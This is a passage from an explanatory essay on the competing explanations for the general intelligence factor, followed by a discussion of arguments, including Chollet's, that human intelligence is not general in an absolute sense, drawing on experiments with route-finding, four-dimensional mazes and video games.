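Choosing tests that agree cannot make unrelated abilities correlate, so the positive correlations must come from something about the people who take the tests. Charles Spearman proposed the obvious explanation, a single common cause. Psychologists have since proposed three explanations that don't require one: tests may draw on overlapping sets of many small elements, abilities may help one another grow during childhood, or most tests may depend on a few of the same attention processes. All four explanations can produce much the same correlations, so the correlations alone cannot show which is right.

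### One common cause

In Spearman's account, every person has some amount of a general quantity, which he compared to a mental energy that powers many specialised engines. The correlation between two tests should then equal the product of their loadings on this quantity. For example, a vocabulary test with a loading of 0.8 and a puzzle test with a loading of 0.6 should correlate at 0.48. Among people with the same amount of the general quantity, the correlation should be zero, because nothing else in the account connects the two tests.

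That prediction was easy to test, and it failed. The data from Spearman's schoolboys roughly fitted it, but in larger and more varied batteries, tests with similar content still correlated after psychologists had allowed for the general factor. In the Scottish sample, for example, the tests using block patterns and cut-up figures still correlated. Cosma Shalizi, in *g, a Statistical Myth*, doubts that anyone still seriously defends the theory in its original form. Modern defenders of a common cause put it at the top of a hierarchy and add separate causes for the broad abilities below it.

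Researchers who attribute the correlations to a common cause have not agreed on what it is. Arthur Jensen called it "a biologically based variable" but never really identified it, according to *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017). Candidates include brain size, working memory and the speed at which the brain processes information. In 2018, David Geary proposed the efficiency of mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. The lack of agreement doesn't refute the account, since biologists accepted genes long before they knew what genes were made of. But an unidentified cause doesn't explain how a person solves a puzzle, or why children get better at it.

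### Many independent elements

In 1916, the educational psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice throws to show that a general factor can appear without a general cause. Suppose the mind contains *N* small elements, and each person has more of some than others. The amounts are independent, so having a lot of one element doesn't make a person more likely to have a lot of another. Each element has a variance of 1, and a test score is the sum of the elements that the test uses. Test A uses a random fraction *p* of the elements, and test B uses a random fraction *q*.

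Variances of independent quantities add up, so the variance of test A is *Np* and the variance of test B is *Nq*. Any given element has a chance of *p* × *q* of belonging to both tests, so they can be expected to share *Npq* elements. Only the shared elements make the two scores rise and fall together, which means that the covariance, the average product of the two scores' distances from their means, is also *Npq*. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

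*Npq* / √(*Np* × *Nq*) = √(*pq*)

If there are 1,000 elements and two tests use fractions of 0.36 and 0.64 of them, the tests use 360 and 640 elements and share about 230. The correlation is 230 divided by √(360 × 640), or 230/480, which is 0.48. The total number of elements cancels out, but with only a few elements the overlap would vary a lot by chance.

This is the same correlation as in Spearman's account of the vocabulary and puzzle tests, because √(*pq*) is √*p* × √*q*, here 0.6 × 0.8. Each test therefore behaves as if its loading were the square root of the fraction of the elements it uses. This model fits the hierarchy in Spearman's table equally well. A loading of 0.96 for classics would mean that classics used 92% of the boys' elements, and 0.65 for music would mean that music used 42%. McFarland (2012), in *A single g factor is not necessary to simulate positive correlations*,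 cites a 2007 proof by David Bartholomew that the two models are statistically indistinguishable.

Shalizi simulated a version of Thomson's model. He invented eleven tests that drew on 2,766 independent abilities, only three of which were common to all the tests, and gave them to 1,000 simulated people. A single factor accounted for 48% of the variance, and the scores passed a standard check of whether one factor is enough. When he repeated the simulation a thousand times with new tests, a single factor accounted for 29% of the variance on average. As he admits, the simulated scores fit a single factor better than real ones do, since real batteries such as Wechsler's fail that check. A realistic version would have to let tests with similar content share more abilities than they would by chance.

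Thomson's model also assumes that an element never makes anyone worse at a test. McFarland examined this assumption by simulating ten tests that depended on eight independent abilities. When an ability was as likely to lower a score as to raise it, the correlations averaged zero. When each ability nearly always worked in the same direction, they averaged 0.72, and a common rule for counting factors gave just one factor in 90 of 100 simulated tables. The assumption is plausible for something like resisting distraction, which helps with most tests and rarely does harm. But the model can produce a general factor only if some such consistency exists in the real world.

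Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck objected that some very narrow tests have high loadings on *g*, although a narrow test should use few elements. They also pointed out that repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards, which look closely related, often correlate only modestly. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that these findings are robust. Even if they are, we can't tell how many elements a test uses by looking at it. A test that seems narrow might use many, which makes the model difficult to refute.

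### Abilities that help one another grow

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities begin independent and become correlated because they help one another develop. A child who knows more words can follow more explanations, and a child who reasons well can work out what a new word means from the sentence around it. They called this mutualism and borrowed the mathematics from ecology, where it describes species that benefit from one another's presence. Ability *i* grows at the rate

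d*xᵢ*/d*t* = *aᵢ* × *xᵢ* × (1 − *xᵢ*/*Kᵢ*) + *aᵢ* × (the sum of *Mᵢⱼ* × *xᵢ* × *xⱼ*/*Kᵢ* over all other abilities *j*)

Here *xᵢ* is the current level of ability *i* and *aᵢ* is how fast it grows. *Kᵢ* is the limit it would reach by itself, which depends on the child's genes and environment. The first part of the equation is growth that slows as the ability nears this limit. In the second part, *Mᵢⱼ* is how much ability *j* helps ability *i*.

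Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero. A little algebra shows that each ability then equals its own limit plus the help it gets from the others:

*xᵢ* = *Kᵢ* + (the sum of *Mᵢⱼ* × *xⱼ*)

Suppose vocabulary and reasoning help each other with a strength of 0.2. A child with a limit of 10 in both will reach 12.5 in both. A child with the same reasoning limit but a vocabulary limit of 20 will reach 22.9 in vocabulary and 14.6 in reasoning. The second child reasons better only because of the higher vocabulary limit. If the limits are uncorrelated and vary equally across a population, the levels people reach in the two abilities will correlate at 0.38.

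The help can be much weaker if there are more abilities. If each of sixteen abilities helps every other with a strength of 0.05, the correlations are 0.51, about as high as in many real test batteries. Van der Maas and colleagues showed that when all the interactions are equally strong, the model implies exactly the same correlations as a single common cause with equal loadings. The model can also produce a hierarchy if some groups of abilities help one another more than others do.

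### Overlapping processes of attention

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published process overlap theory in 2016. It develops Thomson's model by specifying what the elements are and making some more likely than others to take part. Some elements are executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind or ignoring a distraction, which tests of every kind use. Others are specific to one kind of content, such as words or shapes. No single process is necessary for every item on every test, as *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (2021) stresses, so the theory contains no general ability. Under the theory, tests correlate because they use many of the same executive processes.

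Thomson's elements add up, but in process overlap theory some weaknesses cannot be offset. A person can make up for a weak spatial process with another spatial process, but cannot make up for a weak executive process. Someone who loses track of the rules on half the items of a puzzle test cannot score above half, however good their spatial skills are. This would explain why several studies have found higher correlations between tests among people with low scores. A weak executive process lowers all of their scores, while people with strong executive processes differ mainly in their specific skills.

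The theory has some experimental support. In *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (2023), people solved pattern puzzles while doing a second task. Their puzzle scores fell when the second task occupied their executive control, but not when it occupied only their short-term memory for sounds or images. This suggests that executive control matters for one important kind of test, but we would expect the same result if executive control were a single common cause.

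Research on individual differences gives process-overlap theory less support. In *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* (2021), Gidon Frischkorn and Claudia von Bastian found only small and inconsistent correlations between people's executive processes and what their scores on different reasoning tests had in common. Tests of executive processes are known to be unreliable, which may be part of the reason. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* (2023) favors the theory partly because it is better for equity, but that is a reason to build tests differently, not evidence of what causes the correlations.

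### Evidence from development

If abilities start out uncorrelated, *g* should be weak in small children and grow stronger as they get older. Gignac (2014), in *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory*, looked for this in data from 5,200 people aged 2½ to 90. He estimated how much of the variance in total scores *g* accounted for at each age. The share rose only slightly between 2½ and about 10, and much or all of the rise seemed to come from differences in the number of subtests each age group took. He concluded that the data did not confirm mutualism, though he acknowledged important limitations.

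A child of 2½ has already spent a long time learning to talk and handle objects, so abilities might have become correlated before anyone could test them. Gignac's result therefore counts against *g* building up slowly over the school years, but not against it building up earlier. The result is also no help in deciding between a common cause and Thomson's elements, because neither account requires *g* to strengthen with age.

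Following the same people over time is a more direct test, since mutualism predicts that people who are good at one thing will improve faster at another. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues, 2017) used vocabulary and pattern-reasoning scores from 785 people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom were tested again about a year and a half later. It compared three models. In the first, both scores depended on *g* and changed because *g* changed. In the second, which comes from Cattell, reasoning helped vocabulary grow, but vocabulary did not help reasoning. In the third, the mutualism model, each helped the other grow.

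The mutualism model fitted best by a wide margin, though the size of the margin depended on how the *g* model treated age. On one standard criterion, the odds against the *g* model were about two million to one, but they fell to roughly 35 to one when age could affect both *g* and the individual tests. The study also measured *g* very narrowly, with only two tests. People with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning (a standardised effect of 0.20), and better reasoners gained more in vocabulary (0.14). Two years later, Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same two-way pattern in 227 children aged 6 to 8, tested three times.

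However, this pattern can appear even when no ability influences another. Suppose two people get the same score on a reasoning test, but one has a much larger vocabulary. Because the two abilities correlate, the person with the larger vocabulary is probably the better reasoner and underperformed on the first test, so their reasoning score will tend to rise when they are retested. If the vocabulary and reasoning tests correlate at 0.5, each has a reliability of 0.8 and nobody's ability changes, then among people with the same first reasoning score, each extra standard deviation of vocabulary predicts a gain of 0.13 standard deviations in reasoning. This could explain some of the effect in these studies.

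*Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence* (Sorjonen, Melin and Melin, 2026) raises this sort of doubt about the 2017 study and a new one by Ren and colleagues. Ren and colleagues had tested 160 Chinese schoolchildren three times and concluded that reasoning and the ability to learn associations reinforce each other. Sorjonen and colleagues could not get the original data, so they simulated data with the same correlations and fitted five models. The type of model Ren and colleagues had used gave a clear effect of associative learning on later reasoning, but the effect of reasoning on later associative learning was not statistically significant.

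They then ran the analysis backwards in time. If one ability raises the other, the sign of the effect should flip, but it stayed positive. In a model of simple change, neither ability influenced the other. A fifth model, in which the two abilities had no effect on each other and only shared good and bad days, also fitted the data well. These results don't show that mutualism is false, but they do show that a positive coupling in a study of this type is weak evidence for it.

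Another study, *Executive Function and Language Expression in Preschool Children* (2026), found an influence in one direction only. Children whose language was better than usual for them had better executive function at the next test (effects of 0.16 to 0.33), while the reverse effects were between 0 and 0.06. Mutualism is compatible with this result because its interactions may be sparse, weak or one-sided, as *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* (2024) explains. But if two-way and one-way effects both count in its favour, these studies are only a weak test of it. An experiment that raised one ability and then measured the others would be a better test, although van der Maas and colleagues acknowledge that training one ability often does little to improve abilities that are not closely related to it.

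### Brain damage and brain scans

Brain injuries are closer to an experiment, since they damage part of the brain and we can see which abilities suffer. Neurologists have long known of patients who lost a single ability, such as recognising faces or finding words, and kept most of the others. Shalizi, following the philosopher Clark Glymour, complains that factor analysis predicted none of these patterns. Jensen and Eysenck used the same kind of case against Thomson, arguing that if every test uses elements from all over the brain, damage should impair everything a little.

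Both arguments are weaker than they look. Modern hierarchies of abilities include specific factors as well as *g*, so they allow for a narrow loss after an injury. Thomson's elements don't need to be spread evenly over the brain. If the elements for handling words lie close together, damage there will mostly affect verbal ability.

In 2021, John Protzko and Roberto Colom used evidence from brain lesions to compare these kinds of model. They concluded that damage to one part of the cortex causes local deficits and does not lower all abilities. They argued that this favours models in which one ability can fail without lowering the others it correlates with, which include Thomson's and one version of the common-cause account. The finding is a problem for mutualism if abilities still support one another in adults, because a person in the example above who lost all their vocabulary would then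 drop from 12.5 to 10 in reasoning. The problem disappears if this support matters only while the abilities are growing.

Other studies have looked for places in the brain where damage lowers *g* itself. In 2010, Jan Gläscher and colleagues compared brain scans with Wechsler scores in 241 patients and linked lower *g* to damage in a limited network of frontal and parietal regions and the fibres that connect them. That year, Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues studied 80 patients and found that reasoning suffered in proportion to damage in certain frontal and parietal regions that are active during many kinds of task. Damage elsewhere in those lobes had no such effect.

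These findings rule out the idea that *g* depends equally on every part of the brain. They fit process overlap theory well, because executive processes are thought to depend on these regions, but they also fit a common cause located there. A lesion the size of a walnut destroys millions of connections at once, so researchers can't tell from it whether those connections served one process or many. A common cause such as the efficiency of mitochondria would have no specific location, so no study of local damage could find it.

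Brain scans of healthy people have not revealed an obvious candidate for a common cause. *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome* (2026) combined 818 connections between brain regions into scores that correlated with people's *g* at between 0.08 and 0.26, so even the best scores accounted for only about 7% of the differences in *g* between people. Scans are crude, and better ones might predict *g* more accurately, but so far they point to many small contributions.

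### Evidence from genes

Psychologists often defend *g* by saying that it is highly heritable, meaning that genetic differences account for much of the variation in it. Shalizi replies that heritability is not evidence about the number of causes. Height and the level of certain fats in the blood are both heritable, so a meaningless score that adds the two will be heritable as well. If each of Thomson's elements were partly genetic, the *g* they produce would be heritable too.

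Modern genetic studies can go further because they examine many places in the genome where people's DNA differs. In *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits*, de la Fuente, Davies and colleagues (2021) used seven tests from the UK Biobank, a large health study. The number of people who took each test ranged from 11,263 to 331,679. They estimated genetic correlations, which measure how far the DNA differences associated with higher scores on one test are also associated with higher scores on another. These correlations were all positive and averaged 0.53, while the ordinary correlations between test scores averaged 0.23.

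A genetic general factor accounted for 58% of the genetic variance on average, but its share ranged from 9% for a test of how fast people press a button when two cards match to 95% for a test in which they connect numbers and letters in alternating order. If a DNA difference works only through a common cause, its effects on the seven tests should be proportional to their loadings on the general factor. The study found 30 loci significantly associated with that factor. At 24 loci, including three of those 30, the effects clearly departed from the expected pattern.

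One of the 24 loci is in the gene *APOE*, which affects the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Its effects mostly followed the tests' loadings, but it barely affected a test of verbal and numerical reasoning on which older and younger participants did about equally well. Participants were roughly 40 to 75 years old, so this locus probably reflects how brains age. Such a cause can look a lot like *g* in an older population but would be nearly undetectable in schoolchildren.

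De la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge that these results cannot settle what causes the positive correlations. A DNA difference could affect scores on many tests by changing a common cause, or by changing an element that many tests use. If mutualism is right, the DNA difference could affect one ability in early childhood and reach the others through that ability. Partner choice can also create genetic correlations. If people with large vocabularies tend to have children with people who are good at puzzles, their children will inherit DNA differences linked to both abilities, even if those differences are biologically unrelated.

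A more recent study found a weaker general factor in the genetic data. *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability* (Procopio, Keser and colleagues, 2025) combined the same seven tests with five tests of reading and language, and the general factor's share of the genetic variance fell to 47%. Genetic correlations averaged 0.59 among the first seven tests and 0.84 among the five language tests, but only 0.32 between the two sets. Age may explain part of that gap, since children and young adults took the language tests.

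When Procopio and colleagues removed the general factor, the average genetic correlation fell from 0.45 to −0.07. Removing the best-fitting common factor would also bring the average close to zero if Thomson's elements had produced the correlations, so the fall does not prove that they had a single cause.

A single genetic factor doesn't describe the data well across a wider choice of UK Biobank tests. *Genomic insights into the shared and distinct genetic architecture of cognitive function* (2024) analysed twelve of them and found that one factor scored 0.71 on an index of fit for which researchers usually want at least 0.95. Three correlated factors scored 0.96. Londono-Correa, de la Fuente and colleagues (2026) separated the genetics of reaction time, reasoning and acquired knowledge, and found that the genetic links between these abilities and psychiatric disorders differ in strength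 and even in direction. If a single cause produced nearly all the genetic overlap between the abilities, we would expect those links to be more alike. The differences could still fit a hierarchy with a modest common cause at the top.

The evidence is strongest against the simplest theories. Neither a single cause nor a random draw from a single pool of elements can explain the correlations on its own. Several of the mechanisms may well operate together. Kievit and colleagues suggest that children might differ consistently from an early age, whatever the reason, and that mutualism might then amplify the differences.

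### Three ways for g to be real

People who ask whether *g* is real may be asking whether something inside each person causes that person's performance, whether there is a real pattern in how people differ, or only whether *g* is a useful summary of test scores.

The weakest of these claims is that g is useful. Shalizi imagines a score that combines intelligence tests, physical fitness and good looks. All three predict success in life, so the combined score might predict it better than IQ does, but nobody would conclude that it measures a single thing that makes people succeed.

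Van der Maas and colleagues use thermometers and economic indexes to explain the difference between a cause and a summary. If twenty thermometers rise together, temperature makes them rise. An economic index summarises many figures that tend to move together, but it doesn't cause any of them. Factor analysis gives the same kind of output in both cases.

The psychologist Edwin Boring took a much more modest view, writing in the *New Republic* in 1923 that "Intelligence is what the tests test." He meant this as a starting point, though people often quote it as a joke or a confession. The tests evidently measured something, and he wanted psychologists to begin with that and add to the definition only as they learned more. The stricter version of this idea is operationalism, the view that a scientific term means nothing beyond the procedure for measuring it.

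Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued in 2003 that operationalism does not fit the way psychologists use factor models. If each test defines its own concept, as operationalism holds, two different tests can't measure the same thing. Yet psychologists constantly ask whether two tests do, and the near-perfect correlations between the general factors of separate batteries suggest that they can. A psychologist who says that *g* explains why the tests correlate is therefore committed to the view that *g* exists apart from any test.

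The same paper also argued that even if differences in *g* cause differences in scores, it doesn't follow that *g* is at work inside any one person. If we tested one woman every day for a year, her scores would go up and down with her sleep and mood, and they might show one factor, four factors or none. To show that *g* is a mechanism inside people, psychologists would need evidence about individuals, but most of the data on *g* come from testing many people once each.

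In 2014, van der Maas, Kees-Jan Kan and Borsboom defended Boring's slogan in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously.* They argued that if mutualism is right, *g* is an index with no causal role, and looking for it in the brain or the genes is pointless. On this view, an IQ score is just a weighted sum, and psychologists should choose the weights that make the most useful predictions. This is compatible with what Borsboom and his colleagues had argued in 2003, that anyone who treats *g* as a cause must believe it exists, because the 2014 article does not treat *g* as a cause.

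Their conclusion depends on mutualism, which the evidence doesn't establish. If a common cause such as nerve speed explained the correlations instead, *g* would be real in a strong sense. Differences in nerve speed would cause the differences in scores, and each person would have a nerve speed. Identical clones would each have one too, though there would be no *g* among them because they wouldn't differ in it.

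In Thomson's model, *g* corresponds to a quantity in a person but not to a mechanism. The quantity is the total of all the person's elements, including those that no test uses. A test that uses a fraction *p* of the elements will correlate with this total at √*p*, which is exactly its loading on the general factor. So *g* would measure how well supplied a person is with elements overall. That is a fact about the person in the same way that total wealth is, even though nobody spends all their wealth on a single purchase. In process overlap theory, the executive processes are real and contribute to test performance, and *g* summarises how well several of them function.

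Van der Maas and colleagues describe the positive correlations in Thomson's model as "essentially a measurement artifact," because they would disappear if each test measured only one element. This supports the view that *g* comes from test design less than it seems to, because the researchers also think that such tests are probably impossible to write. Tasks outside psychology, such as translating Latin, repairing an engine and planning a journey, also require many things at once. If some of those things are the same, people who do one task well will tend to do the others well, whether or not anybody tests them.

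None of the rival accounts implies, as the correlation argument does, that a different choice of tests could make the positive correlations go away. In mutualism, for example, abilities become correlated while children learn to talk and reason, years before most of them take an intelligence test. Someone can therefore reject a single common cause and still hold that *g* describes a real pattern in how people differ.

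A common cause would not prove that *g* is intelligence. If people differed mainly in how much they cared about doing well on tests, their scores on different tests would be correlated. Motivation would then be the single cause inside each person that Spearman wanted.

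## The argument that tests contain only what humans can do

Whatever makes mental tests correlate, people wrote all of those tests for other people to take. The range argument starts from this restriction. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, asks whether human intelligence is general in an absolute sense or is only a broad ability that happens to suit human life. His reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

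1. Intelligence tests contain only tasks that people can understand and that at least some people can do.
2. These tasks are a small part of all the tasks there could be.
3. Good results within one range of tasks don't show how well anyone would do outside it.
4. Human success on intelligence tests, and the general factor in the scores, therefore don't show that human intelligence is general in an absolute sense.

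Chollet also claims that human intelligence is highly specialised. The three premises don't support that claim, because they would also be true of a mind that could do much more but had never taken a harder test. The claim needs separate evidence that people fail on tasks outside the usual range.

### Why impossible tasks drop out of tests

Test makers have a good reason to leave out impossible tasks, since an item that nobody passes has no variance and can't help to rank people. If 50 people out of 100 pass an item, it separates each of them from each of the other 50, which ranks 2,500 pairs. If only one person passes, it ranks 99 pairs. If nobody passes, it ranks none, and its correlation with other items is undefined because calculating it would require dividing by a standard deviation of zero.

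Suppose a publisher added a thousand impossible questions to an IQ test with a hundred ordinary ones. Nobody could get more than 100 out of 1,100, but everyone's IQ would stay the same, because IQ depends only on rank. The general factor wouldn't change either. Chollet is right that neither one measures how much humans can't do.

Test designers drop items that everybody passes for the same reason. Tests for adults leave out everyday skills such as recognising a chair or following a simple conversation, although engineers found some of these much harder to automate than chess. So an IQ test omits many of the things humans do best, as well as the things they can't do at all. It isn't a good measure of breadth, and people who call humans general usually point to what humans do outside tests. To answer them, the range argument has to apply to those activities too.

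### The comparison with physical fitness

Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness. He expects, from intuition rather than data, that people's results in a sprint, a marathon, a swim, sit-ups and basketball throws would all correlate, and that we would find a general physical factor much like what people ordinarily call fitness. Yet even the fittest person could not survive on the surface of Venus or in the atmosphere of Jupiter. The factor would describe how people differ in the few environments that suit human bodies, but it would not measure how narrow that range of environments is.

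Chollet is also struck that human bodies, which evolved for running on the African savanna, can climb Mount Everest and play basketball. He thinks this is because evolution favours adaptability, and that the same is true of minds, which can learn the piano and linear algebra. He therefore calls humans general, but only "in a limited sense".

The comparison shows that abilities can correlate positively even when their scope is narrow. It is weaker evidence that the mind is as specialised as the body, because people have used their minds to get around the limits of their bodies. For example, they worked out what a body would need on the Moon, built it, and walked there. They have also invented aids to thought, from written numerals to computers. Chollet replies in a footnote that tools and teamwork make people only incrementally more general, never universal.

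What humans can do depends a good deal on whether tools count. One of Chollet's examples of a task that humans can't do is multiplying ten-digit numbers, which by the usual school method takes 100 single-digit multiplications and a lot of adding. People understand the task, but hardly anyone has enough working memory to do it in their head. Anyone who remembers long multiplication can do it with a pencil.

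### Magnus Carlsen and human blind spots

Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) go further than Chollet in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* and deny that human intelligence is general in any meaningful way. They say people call humans general either because an educated adult can do many different things or because humans can specialise in anything from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They consider both reasons circular, since people define generality by what humans do and then hold up humans as the model of it.

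This is a fair objection to some definitions. If "general" means "able to do whatever a human can do", humans are general by definition, just as octopuses would be under a definition based on what octopuses can do. But the definition of general learning capacity doesn't mention humans, and we could have discovered that humans lack it.

Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever. They argue that he is good at chess only by human standards. Computers play far better, and writing a program that beats him is no longer especially difficult. They conclude that humans are bad at chess and fail to notice because they compare themselves only with each other.

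The example shows that human skill is well below the best possible, but not that humans can learn only a narrow range of skills. A learner can pick up a thousand different skills and be second best at all of them. If being general required unbeatable skill, any person or machine that could be outperformed at even one task would fail to qualify. Chollet draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same game. He argues that nobody is born knowing chess or with a specific predisposition for it, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn it. He adds that when a programmer writes a chess program, the intelligence is in the programmer's work and not in the program.

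Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that people feel general only because they can't perceive their own blind spots. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made a similar case earlier, in *Human ≠ AGI* (2020). He counts an agent as general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn, so a single task that machines can learn and humans can't would disqualify humans. His candidates include working out a password from the sound of typing and telling from a photograph of the back of someone's eye whether they smoke. He compares people who test intelligence only on familiar tasks to the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because he can see better there.

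Yampolskiy also quotes a thought experiment by LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain, and neighbouring fibres carry neighbouring parts of the picture. If a surgeon cut the nerve and reconnected the fibres in a random order, LeCun is sure the patient would never learn to see as well as before, even if the operation were done in infancy. A computer could probably undo the scrambling by noting which fibres tend to be active together. Nobody has done the experiment on a person, but LeCun may well be right. People can cope with a much milder rearrangement, however. *Perception, Cognition, and Action in Hyperspaces* (Ogmen, Shibata and Yazdanbakhsh, 2020) describes studies in which people wore glasses that turned the world upside down. With practice they could ride a bicycle through city streets, although for most of them the world never came to look upright.

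All these examples are blind spots that people have found. Nobody can tell from a photograph of an eye whether its owner smokes, but researchers can ask the owner and check a computer's answers. Checking an answer often takes less ability than finding one, so people can describe and score many tasks that they fail at. Some tasks may be so foreign to us that we could neither think of them nor check an answer, and we can't tell how many there are.

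It is also hard to prove that a task is beyond human learning. Yampolskiy suggests estimating how fast people take in information and showing that even 120 years would not be enough, but he doesn't do this for the tasks on his list. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation as something animals do and humans can't do at a high level. Some blind people have taught themselves to detect objects by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, though much less precisely than bats.

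### Whether anyone can put tasks on one scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue against a single scale from less general to more general. They take general intelligence to be the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments, which is close to breadth. To turn that into a number, someone has to divide all possible tasks into types and decide how much each type counts. They argue that every way of doing this is arbitrary. One scoring method might give a system 3.56, but there will always be another that is about as plausible and gives a very different result.

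Suppose one machine can answer 90% of written questions and do 20% of household chores, while another manages 50% of each. If the two types of task count equally, the first machine ranks higher, with an average of 55% against 50%. If we treat cooking, cleaning and laundry as three separate types, and the first machine can do 20% of each, its average falls to 37.5% and it ranks lower, although neither machine has changed.

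This problem is much smaller when we compare people with one another. Human test scores correlate positively, so two psychologists can weight the same tests differently and still rank people in nearly the same order. Chilson and Schwitzgebel underrate this correlation when they rely on Howard Gardner for the view that human abilities correlate poorly, because tests based on Gardner's descriptions produced a large general factor. But the same abilities may not go together in bats, chess programs and people.

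Some comparisons between such different things hold up under nearly any weighting. If a chess program scores 100 for chess and zero for each of 99 other tasks, while a person scores 30 for chess and 50 for each of the others, the program comes out ahead only if chess counts for more than about 42% of the total. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree that chess programs are narrower than humans by almost any plausible measure. One can therefore call humans broader than a chess program without an exact scale.

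The difficulty with weighting also affects the range argument. Chollet writes that human intellect doesn't suit most conceivable tasks, and Goldfeder and colleagues write that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both claims require a way to count tasks. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers could be one task, or about 80 billion billion tasks, one for each pair of numbers. The no-free-lunch theorems do provide a way to count, since they average over every mathematically possible problem, but Chollet points out that the tasks we could actually meet in our universe aren't distributed that way. If every weighting is arbitrary, the claim that humans can do almost nothing is as arbitrary as the claim that they can do almost everything.

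### What happens when people try unfamiliar tasks

Experiments on route-finding are the best support for Chollet's claim that human minds are specialised. People usually see points scattered on a page and try to draw the shortest round trip through all of them. With 60 points there are about 7 × 10⁷⁹ possible routes, yet untrained adults reliably do better than simple computer methods, according to Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod (2006), in *Optimizing and “Pessimizing”*. People are also quick, and Dry, Lee and colleagues (2006), in *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems*, found that solution times grow roughly in proportion to the number of points, at least between 10 and 120 points.

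Chronicle and colleagues also asked people to find the longest route. They reasoned that if the skill came from a general spatial ability, people should do this equally well. People did significantly worse, and a simple rule that always moves to the farthest unvisited point beat them. This isn't because long routes are always harder to find. *Finding Longest Geometric Tours* (Fekete, 2016) shows that if distances run along a grid, like city blocks, a computer can find the longest route in time proportional to the number of points. The problem is hard in some other geometries.

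Chronicle and colleagues thought their result fit a specific, inborn ability to find short routes. But practice could have the same effect, since everyone practises taking short routes and hardly anyone has a reason to look for long ones. The people in these experiments were also untrained, so their poor results don't show that people can't learn the task. Someone who learned the farthest-point rule could follow it with a ruler.

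A newer experiment, reported in the conference abstract *Disentangling perceptual and analytical processes* (Baradaran, VanDrunen and colleagues, 2026), gave people maps of 50 cities in two colours and counted the distance between cities of different colours as double. The routes ranged from 3% to 32% worse than the best possible. Several people visited all the cities of one colour before crossing to the other, which takes only two changes of colour, while one person averaged 22 changes. Most of them did better than a computer model that grouped cities by position and accounted for the doubled distances only as it built the route. People evidently differ a lot on an unfamiliar version of the task, but some adapt to it well.

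Chollet's claim that people are "effectively unable" to handle four dimensions goes too far. Nobody has ever seen a fourth dimension of space, which would be a direction at right angles to length, width and height, but a computer can draw a four-dimensional object on a screen, much as an artist draws a cube on paper. Ogmen and colleagues review experiments that tested whether people can learn to find their way around four-dimensional spaces. In one, five adults practised in four-dimensional mazes for up to an hour a day over several weeks. At the end of each maze they had to point back towards the start, and they did so more accurately than two simulated solvers that used only three-dimensional reasoning. In another, twelve people had up to three hours to explore a hypercube, the four-dimensional version of a cube, and then had to steer to a series of checkpoints. Eight scored at least 70%,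 three did poorly and one dropped out.

Most of these studies had between three and twelve participants, largely students. It is unclear whether anyone learned to picture four dimensions, because one can solve the maze task with algebra, and some of the displays used colour as an extra clue. For the range argument, though, whether people can picture four dimensions matters less than whether they can learn the task, since a person who solves a four-dimensional maze with algebra has still learned to do something no ancestor needed to do.

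Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people depend on familiarity. They built a simple game in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. Nobody told the players the goal. The researchers then changed what the game looked like while leaving its structure and shortest solution alone, and each version went to a different group of 120 people. On average, players took this long to finish and died this often:

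| What the players saw | Minutes | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original game | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks in place of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| No two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks lost among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| No familiar visual cues at all | 20 | 40 |

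In the last version, players wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, so the average time of 20 minutes may well understate the difficulty.

To check whether the changes had simply made the screen harder to read, Dubey and colleagues gave similar versions of a smaller game to a program that learned by trial and error and started with no information about keys or ladders. Most of the changes did not affect how long it took. It took nearly twice as long only when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because it was designed on the assumption that they would. But the program needed about 4 million actions to finish the smaller game, while people needed about 3,000, or 6,500 when the objects no longer looked familiar.

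People therefore learn quickly largely because they bring the right assumptions to a task, but these assumptions can also mislead them. In another game, 30 people headed straight for a princess, while a program that moved at random stumbled on prizes hidden in the empty space and collected almost four times as much reward. People don't need every assumption to hold, though. When the researchers turned the original game on its side, so that things fell sideways, or reversed the arrow keys, players still finished in about three minutes.

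### Limited scope and generality

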